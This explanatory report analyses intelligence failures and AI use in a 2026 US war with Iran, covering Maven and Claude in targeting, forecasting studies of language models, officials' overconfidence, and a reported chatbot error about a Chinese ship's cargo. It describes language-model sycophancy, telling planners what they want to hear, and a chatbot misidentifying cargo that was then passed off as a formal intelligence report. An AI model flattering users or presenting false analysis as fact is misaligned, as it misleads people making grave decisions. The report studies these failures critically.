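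Permission capture is more specific than confirmation bias, because the people around the president can give the optimists enough support to make dissent look timid without agreeing with them. Officials also had recent reasons to be careful. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council after it produced a memo that contradicted the administration on Venezuela. The administration also removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after the agency initially assessed that the June 2025 bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months, not years.

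Others think the agencies failed too. *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?*, also on Just Security, says the agencies were superb at finding people to kill. They recruited a source who could describe Khamenei's routine, and the Mossad reportedly hacked Tehran's traffic cameras. But Washington and Jerusalem seemed repeatedly unprepared for what Iran did next, which suggests that neither had sources who knew the leadership's plans. Specialists had long known that Iran might close Hormuz, so planners could have prepared for it without a spy. The article allows that the president may not have listened.

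The intelligence agencies are also accused of misjudging Iran's missiles. Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, argues in Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War* that they undercounted the missiles by more than 1,000. An American general had put the stock at 3,000 in 2022, and by June 2025 Iran was making at least 50 a month. Rubin also thinks the agencies overestimated the damage from American strikes, which he says destroyed only about a third of the missiles. He adds that they misjudged the range by as much as half, since Iran fired two missiles towards Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. His article is an opinion piece and does not show how he reached the figure of 1,000. At 50 a month, though, Iran could have added about 400 missiles between June 2025 and the war, unless the bombing had slowed production.

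Undercounting an adversary's missiles does not make an estimate of its resolve wrong, but it makes war look less harmful than it would be. In 2026 the agencies judged the regime's staying power well but may have miscounted its weapons. If Rubin is right, this is almost the reverse of 1950, when the CIA tracked Chinese troops well but misjudged Beijing's intentions. The 2026 pattern fits poorly with Yarhi-Milo's finding that agencies concentrate on military hardware, which ought to make them better at counting it than at judging intentions.

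The two explanations are compatible. The council correctly answered whether bombing would bring down the government. Nobody seems to have given the president an equally clear answer about what Iran would hit, how soon and for how long.

### What Maven and Claude did

The American military's main AI tool in the war was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a route of attack and a weapon.

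In late 2024 the companies added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Commanders could then ask the system to list targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The day before the attack, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company had sought guarantees that the military would not use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used Claude anyway. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of uses: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Central Command declined to comment on specific systems, according to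 The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration acknowledged in a federal lawsuit in June that it had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for strikes on Iran.

The reporting describes only one of Claude's three uses in any detail.

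| Reported use | What is public about it | Could it have affected the estimate of resolve? |
|---|---|---|
| Target identification | Lists, rankings, proposed weapons and routes | Not directly |
| Intelligence assessments | Only that it happened | Yes, if the assessments covered Iran's intentions |
| Simulating battle scenarios | Only that it happened | Yes, if the scenarios included Iran's decisions |

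*AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), a briefing by the Soufan Center, a security research group, confirms that the details of all three are not public. Operation Epic Fury is the Pentagon's name for the campaign. "Simulating battle scenarios" could mean asking how Iran's leaders would react to Khamenei's death, but it could equally mean working out how many aircraft would get past a radar, which involves no judgement about resolve.

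The software did its main job quickly. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, at more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The software also helped protect American crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that an air force general credited AI with cutting the time it took to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

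On the first day a missile also hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Central Command's preliminary finding was that its maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had been converted to civilian use. Officials called this human error, and it is unclear whether AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up that kind of error. An old belief about Iran's leaders could go unchallenged in a fast system in the same way.

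### Strikes counted as progress

There is better evidence that AI affected how leaders judged the war after it began. The White House reported that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by the thirty-eighth day, including 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,450 industrial sites. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said the United States had met its military objectives in under 40 days.

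In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein said that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its designers intended. The headline therefore blames AI more than the interviewed officials do.

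Hitting 13,000 targets shows that Iran lost a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how much more Iran would bear. Central Command set the pace, at about 340 targets a day, and the total would have climbed just as fast whether Iran's leaders were about to give in or were prepared to fight for years. American officials made a similar mistake with the body count in Vietnam. Officers there inflated their figures, whereas the count of strikes in Iran may well be accurate, which would make it harder to doubt.

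Speed creates a second problem. In July Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had "mostly exhausted" their list of targets. A commander could mistake this for a sign that Iran had little left, but the list includes only what sensors and analysts can find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran had 10,000 visible military sites and 5,000 well-hidden ones, and that the system found 95% of the visible ones and 20% of the hidden ones. American forces would run out of targets after hitting 10,500 sites, leaving 4,500, of which 4,000 would be hidden. In the spring, American assessments reportedly suggested that Iran could still field up to 70% of its pre-war mobile missile launchers and was reopening bombed sites.

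Feldstein's judgement is an expert's opinion, and no document shows a leader reasoning from the number of strikes to Iran's will. But public statements do follow that pattern. Trump repeatedly declared Iran's missile force "obliterated", and Pentagon briefings gave daily measures of success. Faster targeting gave officials more numbers to use in this way, though it did not create the habit.

### The claim about flattering simulations

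A stronger accusation, which began to circulate in March, is that American planners used AI simulations that predicted a quick collapse of Iran's regime because language models give users the answers they want to hear.

This tendency to agree with the views a user seems to hold, even when those views are wrong, is called sycophancy. Training is one cause. Companies have people rate a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. Raters tend to prefer agreeable and confident answers, so the model learns to agree.

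Cheng and colleagues at Stanford measured the effect in personal advice by giving 11 language models thousands of interpersonal dilemmas, in a study that *Science* published in March 2026. Every model was more approving than people were, and the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, according to a fact-checking entry, *R0056/2026-04-01/C001 — Claim Definition* (2026). If people approved of 40 actions in a hundred, the models would approve of about 60. The dilemmas included 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had clearly agreed that the writer was in the wrong, according to The Federal's *Is AI sycophantic?*. The test did not cover military plans, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the models that the Pentagon uses.

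Sycophancy would seriously mislead a planner who did not allow for it. Suppose a theory of quick collapse has a 15% chance of being right. An impartial model endorses right theories 95% of the time and wrong ones 25% of the time, so its endorsement raises the chance to 40%. A sycophantic model responds to cues about which answer the planner hopes for and endorses wrong theories 75% of the time instead, so its endorsement raises the chance only to 18%. A planner who mistakes the second model for the first will be more than twice as confident as he should be.

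The accusation is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. It appears to originate in an article published on the website House of Saud about three weeks into the war. A repost of the article's opening, *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, states that "AI simulations projected rapid regime collapse" and that AI models forecast securing Hormuz in 12 hours. It doesn't identify the simulations or the officials who saw them. An automated news page with the same headline, *Was the Iran War Caused by AI Psychosis?*, condensed the article and credited the website. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* repeats a similar argument from an analysis it does not name, and sets aside "the specific details of how AI was used". A reader of all three could mistake them for separate confirmations, just as a KGB officer in Moscow could mistake two cables drawn from the British news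 for independent reports.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Central Command used Claude to simulate battles, but gave no results. No solid reporting shows that a simulation predicted a quick collapse, or that any such output reached Trump. The known sources of his optimism were Netanyahu, the Mossad's reported promise of an uprising, and the raid on Venezuela. The military may have had an overly optimistic simulation that nobody has disclosed, but Trump's optimism can be explained without one, because he already had an optimistic theory from an ally he trusted.

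Claude might also not have flattered Trump. In a later test described in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, the model put the chance of rapid collapse at only 10–15%, although it may have benefited from hindsight.

### Writing the estimate down first

Much of the dispute about February 2026 comes from the lack of an official public record. Outsiders learned of the council's assessment, the advisers' objections and the Mossad's promise through leaks, and leakers choose what to reveal. American law requires the president to notify Congress when troops enter hostilities, but not to tell it what the intelligence agencies had predicted.

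Just Security's article on permission capture proposes giving Congress a fixed baseline whenever a president uses force. It would record what the intelligence agencies judged beforehand, how confident they were, what they couldn't find out, who dissented, and the assumptions behind the administration's theory of success. Congress's intelligence committees could then compare later claims with updated assessments. If a president called a campaign decisive, for example, they could check that against the agencies' view of the damage and the adversary's resilience.

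The article also recommends a review board outside the office of the Director of National Intelligence, mandatory reports whenever the agencies substantially revise a judgement, and protected channels for analysts to complain that someone has suppressed or distorted their work. It acknowledges that none of these measures would stop a determined president.

A baseline from February could have shown whether the agencies miscounted Iran's missiles, whether anyone predicted the attacks on the Gulf, and how likely the council thought regime change was. But analysts might write more cautiously for readers in Congress, and cautious estimates are often vague. Asking for a percentage beside each main judgement would help, because nobody could later claim that 15% meant 45%.

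The proposal does not mention software. If planners also had to file each decision aid's output, the question they had asked and the assumptions they had entered, the committees could quickly settle whether a simulation had predicted a rapid collapse. At present nobody seems to have that duty. In January the Pentagon ordered its offices to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June made the reliability of AI a priority, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office responsible for reliability.

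The baseline would also cover only crises in which a president used force. To learn how often the agencies overrate an adversary's resolve, Congress would also need their estimates from crises in which a president held back.

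## Machine forecasts of the Iran war and the weight given to numbers

Before the war, nobody seems to have told President Trump clearly what Iran would hit in return. A language model, which can read a month of news in minutes, might have done so. One group of researchers tested this by showing models only the news available at each point in the crisis. Alex de Waal, who studies conflict and peacemaking, instead asked Claude after the attack for the kind of memo Trump might have received beforehand.

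### Eleven moments in the first week

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the attack, and 6 March. For each one, they gave five language models articles that 12 news outlets had published since the start of February and asked what would happen next. There were 158 articles for the first moment and 1,787 for the last, when the older ones no longer fitted in the prompt. The researchers could check the answers to 42 of the questions within a few weeks. All five models were trained before the war, so they could not simply recall how it went.

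Each answer had to end with a probability. The researchers scored it by how close it was to the outcome, which they counted as 1 if the event had happened by the time they finished writing and 0 if it had not. Giving 80% to an event that happened scored 0.8, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic questions, such as how attacks on tankers would affect oil prices, with 0.79. They scored 0.74 on the outbreak of the war, and 0.67 both on its spread to other countries and on political signalling and leadership.

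This score favors bold forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that assigns it 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that assigns it 100% can expect 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 0.63, possibly only because its forecasts were more cautious than the others'. The researchers acknowledge this effect and advise against using the scores to rank the models.

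The gap between the economic and political scores is also not very reliable, because there were only seven political questions. The models did very badly on one of them, whether bodies such as the United Nations would push for talks, and without it the political average rises to about 0.73.

### How hard Iran would fight

Five of the 42 questions bear most directly on how much Iran's government would endure or whether it would survive. The last column below gives the difference between the five models' highest and lowest probabilities.

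| Question | News up to | Average score | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Iran's strikes stay symbolic? | 28 February | 0.76 | 12 points |
| Could the war trigger an armed rebellion inside Iran? | 28 February | 0.51 | 43 points |
| Would the new leadership escalate rather than negotiate? | 3 March | 0.79 | 15 points |
| Would Iran reduce or halt its attacks on Gulf neighbours? | 6 March | 0.79 | 20 points |
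| Could Iran start to seek a ceasefire or talks? | 6 March | 0.55 | 55 points |

The models were fairly good at judging that Iran would keep fighting in the short run. They did little better than chance on whether Iranians would take up arms against their government and whether Tehran would look for a way out. The rebellion question is the closest to the quick uprising that the Mossad had reportedly promised. On that question, an adviser who consulted one model could have received a figure 43 points away from another model's, even though both were given the same articles.

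The models might have helped leaders anticipate Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, which Trump later said had surprised him. Asked as of 28 February whether these states could become direct targets of Iranian retaliation, the models gave probabilities from 65% to 88%. But the researchers wrote the questions in March, partly from news reports of the crisis, when the attacks were already well known. A White House official in February would have had to think of the question without that knowledge.

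The models' answers also did not treat Iran's restrained reply to the American bombing of June 2025, the most tempting piece of evidence, as a reliable guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer warned against using it as a template, citing an analysis on the website Responsible Statecraft for the view that Iran had since lost its fear of total war. Gemini's answer made the same point in similar language, citing "reports", so both answers may draw on a single analyst. An adviser who saw the two models agree should therefore not count them as two opinions. Picking that analyst's view out of hundreds of articles was still useful, since a busy leader would probably have missed it.

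The models did less well at predicting how far Iran would go. GPT-5.4 predicted that Iran would retaliate "in a measured, layered way" and rated a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz less likely, because it would hurt Iran too. Claude put the chance of full closure at 20–35%, though it rated an attempt to close or mine the strait highly likely. The models' answers changed after the attacks on tankers on 1 March, when the war had already begun. Several then reasoned that a government fighting for survival would accept the loss of its own exports, which is the right way to think about stakes.

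The forecasts of the war's length had the same problem. Before the first strike, every model predicted a fairly quick and clean settlement. GPT-5.4, for example, forecast a narrow nuclear deal with Oman as mediator. Once the bombing began, the models mostly predicted that the fighting would ease within one to eight weeks. By 6 March they were predicting an untidy pause followed by months or years without a real settlement, which was much closer to what happened. A president who consulted these models before deciding would have received the optimistic forecast.

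### Later news in early answers

The study tried to keep the models from seeing information published after each forecast date, but some got through. Claude's answer for 28 February, on whether Iran would retaliate, names Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, though the study's timeline dates his appointment to 3 March and other accounts to 8 March. The same answer lists Iranian strikes on American bases in five countries as having taken place, so its 95% probability of retaliation was not a forecast. The most likely cause is that news sites update a page for days while keeping its original date.

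The other four models answered this question as if the attack on Iran were still hypothetical, and gave 80–90%. So the later news did not shape every answer, but it probably raised some of the scores from the first days.

The models' forecasts for 27 February were about American resolve, since the question then was whether Washington would attack. The articles reported a huge and costly deployment, which is close to an index in Jervis's sense, and "progress" in the Geneva talks, which is only a signal. Claude's answers relied on the deployment and gave a 90% chance of strikes and a 36% chance that Washington would prefer sanctions or diplomacy. GPT-5.4 gave 75% and 60%. These two outcomes are nearly opposites, so each model's probabilities should add up to about 100%, but GPT-5.4's add up to 135%. The wording explains some of the excess, because one question asked what was "likely" and the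 other what "could" happen. A leader who saw only GPT-5.4's first answer would have thought it expected strikes, while one who saw only the second would have thought it expected sanctions or diplomacy.

### A memo written after the event

De Waal's test, which he describes for the World Peace Foundation, was much simpler. He asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the National Security Advisor to the president, using only public material from 26 February or earlier. The memo had to cover the risks of joining an Israeli attack that began with killing Iran's supreme leader, including how Iran would retaliate. Claude produced a memo with four scenarios in about four minutes.

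- A prolonged regional war: 40–50%.
- A stalemate in which Iran's hardliners consolidate their power: 35–45%.
- A rapid political collapse: 10–15%.
- A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, which the memo called the Venezuela model: close to zero.

The memo predicted that Iran would close Hormuz, activate its allied militias and strike American and Gulf facilities without waiting for the military situation to become clear. It also warned that Israel might accept years of attrition that the United States could not sustain. These predictions closely matched what followed. The memo gave almost no chance to the outcome that Trump was still using as a comparison for Iran in December.

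But de Waal requested the memo after the attack, so Claude may have known the outcome. He confirmed that every source it cited was dated 26 February or earlier, though Claude could still have used knowledge it did not cite. It could have learned about the war in training, if he used a recent enough version, or from a web search while writing. Either would affect which February articles it chose and how much weight it gave them. Li and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that telling a model to pretend it does not know an outcome does not reproduce real ignorance.

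The prompt also gave the model hints by specifying the killing of the supreme leader and asking how Iran would retaliate. The question directed the model to consider retaliation, and one of the main mistakes in February was paying too little attention to it.

Even so, the memo illustrates why a number can be more useful than a word. In the previous section's example, attacking made sense only if the chance of success was above 29%. The memo's estimate of 10–15% is well below that, whereas the word "unlikely" could support either choice. The estimate may still have been wrong. Iran's government did not collapse, but an event with a 40% chance also fails to happen most of the time.

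### How good AI forecasters have become

Machine forecasts can be judged more fairly if they are collected before anyone knows the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this by putting the same questions to AI programs, called bots, and to a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of the ten best bots against the professionals in each season, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

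| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, since two equally skilled teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 93% of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging in more bots made the forecast much worse than using only the best ones.

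The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that AI probably matches people with unusually good forecasting records on that benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks the best language models are now close to the best human forecasters on political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

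On some questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it. A program could therefore have earned a respectable score by copying the price, but copying may not help in a crisis. For a question such as whether Tehran would accept a blockade for a year, there may be no market, or only one whose bettors know no more than newspaper readers.

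Most questions in these contests are also about subjects other than an adversary's resolve. Typical ones in the spring round asked how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before a certain date. Skill at such questions is evidence of skill at forecasting, which makes a good AI system's view of a crisis hard to dismiss. But it is weaker evidence of skill at judging resolve, which the adversary is trying to conceal, than of skill at predicting Tesla's deliveries, which the company publishes every quarter.

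### Checking a 10% forecast

A leader's trust in a stated probability should depend on the forecaster's calibration. If an aid is well calibrated, about thirty of every hundred events it gives a 30% chance should happen. A single forecast can't be checked this way. A general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If one crisis in ten ends in war, an aid that always gives a 10% chance of war is perfectly calibrated but does not help a leader identify which crises are more likely to end in war.

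Suppose that an aid keeps saying there is a 10% chance that the adversary will fight, when the true chance is 30%. In the first section's example this error made a bad bet look like a good one. To detect it, someone must collect similar crises in which the aid said 10% and count how many ended in fighting. The share observed in n crises varies by chance around the true share p, with a standard error (its typical distance from p) of

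√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 21, the standard error is √(0.21/21) = 0.1. The gap between 10% and 30% is then two standard errors, which is roughly where statisticians start to treat a difference as real. So it takes about 20 comparable crises to detect an error of that size. Even then, reviewers who reject the 10% figure whenever five or more of the 21 adversaries fight will miss the error about one time in five.

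Telling smaller probabilities apart takes many more cases. By the same rule, it takes about 350 crises to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, as a leader facing a nuclear power may have to do.

The 20 crises have to be comparable, but Korea in 1950, the Falklands in 1982 and Iran in 2026 differ in stakes, in weapons and in what the attacker demanded. The aid must also have made its forecasts beforehand, and companies replace their models so quickly that no version will be in use for 20 serious crises. Governments could run the test on smaller decisions, such as how a rival will respond to a naval patrol or new sanctions. An aid that fails there should not advise on war, but passing would show that it is calibrated only for minor incidents.

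### What officials do with a number

A well-calibrated aid helps only if the people who receive its forecasts can use them. In several studies, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman has tested how national security officials handle probabilities, and the results give some support to both sides of the argument about numbers.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is nearly the opposite of what critics of numerical forecasts would expect. They argue that a precise figure looks more scientific than it is and can give false confidence, as the body count did in Vietnam.

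Unlike a count of the dead, a probability expresses uncertainty. A reader can take in "950,765 enemy dead" without thinking about the enemy's will, but "30% chance of failure" makes the reader think about failing. The experiments therefore suggest only that a forecast of the relevant outcome may be safer with a number than without one. They do not support the use of strike totals or the KGB's score for Soviet power.

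In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the CIA's planned invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but the report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". Its author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", and Kennedy took it as favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts this misunderstanding and tests the effect of vague language using 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Rounding numerical forecasts into the broad categories that intelligence analysts express in words made them less accurate.

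The case against numbers is stronger when officials have to make the estimates themselves. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* also found that people were more overconfident when they used numbers to estimate probabilities, especially if they were already poor at estimating them.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured overconfidence on a much larger scale. At four military colleges in North America and Europe, 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries made more than 63,000 estimates of the chance that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more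 than a quarter of the time.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Unlike the score for the Iran questions, it does not reward exaggeration. If a statement has a 70% chance of being true, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while answering 100% gives 0.30. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. They could tell which statements were likelier than others, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

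An official who is 90% sure that an adversary will back down puts the chance of a fight at 10%. That is below the 20% threshold in the first section's example, so escalating looks worthwhile, with an expected value of +0.5. But if officials this confident are right only 57% of the time, the chance of a fight is 43% and the expected value is 0.57 − 1.72 = −1.15. A leader who knew how often such officials are wrong would want an outside forecast.

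The survey measured quick intuitions about facts and involved no real decisions. Respondents were even more overconfident when Friedman asked for forecasts, although those questions may have been harder. He also notes that an earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious. Careful review inside an agency may correct some of the bias. But leaders often decide quickly and on instinct, as Galtieri did about Britain, so the survey is probably a better guide to their judgments than the Canadian study.

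Two of Friedman's results suggest how to use a machine's forecast, and the first concerns how the question is phrased. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should total 100%, but across 280 pairs they totaled 110%. People find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false, and GPT-5.4's 135% on American intentions looks like the same fault. An adviser could therefore ask an aid both whether Iran will give way and whether it will fight on. If the two answers total much more than 100%, neither deserves much trust.

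Friedman also found that the bias is easy to reduce. A random group of participants received a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), almost entirely because they became more cautious. The gain was modest, and nobody knows how long it lasts. The trained officials still did worse than someone answering 50% every time.

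Friedman also had some officials answer in words instead of numbers, and they were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. This result is somewhat at odds with the earlier experiments, in which numbers made people's own estimates worse. It suggests that banning numbers from briefings would leave most of the overconfidence in place and make it harder to detect.

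### Seeing the other side's fear

All these studies test whether a machine or a person can correctly estimate the probability of an outcome. International relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could also help by prompting decision-makers to consider why an adversary is acting as it does. They summarise their case in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs from an Australian research project.

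Wheeler and Holmes start from what they call security dilemma sensibility. A leader has it if he is open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognises that his own actions may have caused that fear. This is hard in a nuclear crisis because the leader is frightened too. AI has no emotions, so Wheeler and Holmes think it could search historical and current data for patterns that frightened people miss, and suggest motives other than aggression. They use the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer 83 as thought experiments. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a similar system, in which one specialised model would work out the adversary's perceptions while others mapped the steps of escalation or looked for ways to end the crisis.

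Able Archer is a good example for the argument, because the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised the American agencies for offering only one explanation of Soviet behaviour. An aid that listed genuine fear as a second possibility would have partly met that criticism. The Iran study offers some evidence that language models can reason this way. For example, their output included the point that a new Iranian leader under attack would have to look strong to survive at home, which made concessions unlikely.

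Hindsight weakens the thought experiments, because everyone now knows how both crises ended, and the training data of any model trained on the histories would include the outcomes. The experiments also don't show that a leader would listen. Wheeler and Holmes themselves warn that relying too much on AI could crowd out direct contact between leaders, which is how trust usually develops.

Fear can also be the wrong explanation. In October 1973 Israeli analysts attributed some of Egypt's preparations to fear of an Israeli attack, when Egypt was about to attack. The sensibility that Wheeler and Holmes recommend helped to mislead them. An aid that suggested fear in every crisis would have been useful in 1983 and harmful in 1973. To be useful in both, it would have to estimate how likely fear was compared with the other explanations and identify which observations would count against it. In 1973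 one such observation would have been soldiers clearing minefields along the canal, since an army that expects to be attacked usually wants its minefields left in place.

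## The Chinese ship report of 2026 and experiments on trust in AI analysis

Advisers can check a machine's forecast only if they know a machine made it. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had supplied the report's central claim.

### From the analyst's desk to the boarding party

The episode became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war with Iran, a report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Raw Story's summary of CNN's account, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the report's author was at Special Operations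 Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in the Asia-Pacific region.

The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

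Commanders treated the claim as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then called off the boarding.

All public information about the episode comes from four people whom CNN did not name, and not all of them vouched for every part of the account. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes a long extract that shows which sources supported which parts.

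| Claim | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| US forces made plans to intercept the ship | All four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. So outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread an ordinary item that also has nuclear uses. Human analysts made the second kind of mistake in 2002, when the CIA concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying for artillery rockets were parts for uranium centrifuges.

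Many other outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it, and at least one changed it. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the special operations analyst found that AI had generated the report, while in CNN's version the analyst wrote it and other officials found the problem. The difference matters for designing safeguards because the Jerusalem Post's version suggests that the person using the chatbot will catch its errors.

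### Which checks failed

The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts, but either did not do so or did not notice the mismatch. The formatting then hid the fact that a machine had drawn the conclusion, which would have been the most useful warning. Commanders had no common procedure for finding this out. According to CNN's sources, different parts of the government used different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

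Officials caught the error through the long-standing practice of going back to the raw intelligence, but nobody has reported what prompted them to do it. If every boarding gets such a review, the military had a working safeguard, though a very late one, but if somebody just happened to be curious, the outcome depended on luck. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that sources also told CNN of similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community. The sources did not say how many, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct, so the episode cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

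False reports about Chinese cargo also predate chatbots. In July 1993 American officials accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. "Almost started a war" therefore describes an outcome that one source feared, which was possible but perhaps not the most likely. But the *Yinhe* case is only weak reassurance, because Beijing had agreed to that inspection, and its restraint then does not show how it would respond to armed Americans boarding a ship in wartime.

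### What false cargo would suggest about Beijing

The chatbot's error concerned a physical fact, but officials would naturally have used that fact to judge China's intentions. If they assumed the parts were for Iran's nuclear weapons programme, they would see China taking an extreme risk, and doing so in secret rather than for show. In Jervis's terms, the shipment would look like an index of how far Beijing was willing to go for Tehran.

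An example with invented numbers shows how much a small rate of false reports matters here. An analyst starts by putting the chance that China is prepared to run grave risks for Iran at 5%. A China willing to run those risks would have such a shipment at sea 10% of the time, and a more cautious China 0.1% of the time. If reports of shipments were always right, one report would raise the estimate to 84%. If the process also produced a false report 1% of the time, whatever China was doing, the estimate would rise only to 34%, and with false reports 5% of the time, only to 13%. Shipments from a cautious China would be so rare that even a 1% rate of false reports would produce about ten false alarms for every real shipment.

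The cargo claim would also have distorted the estimate of how China would respond to a boarding. American officials could expect China to play the matter down if they had caught it smuggling nuclear parts, and to be outraged if they had seized a harmless ship. Suppose the chance of serious retaliation is 10% if China is guilty and 40% if it is innocent. Officials who are 95% sure of the report would put the chance at 11.5%, below the 20% threshold from the first section's example. With B = 1 and C = 4, boarding would seem to have an expected value of about +0.4. If the cargo is harmless, the chance of retaliation is actually 40% and seizing the ship gains nothing, so B is 0 and the expected value is −1.6.

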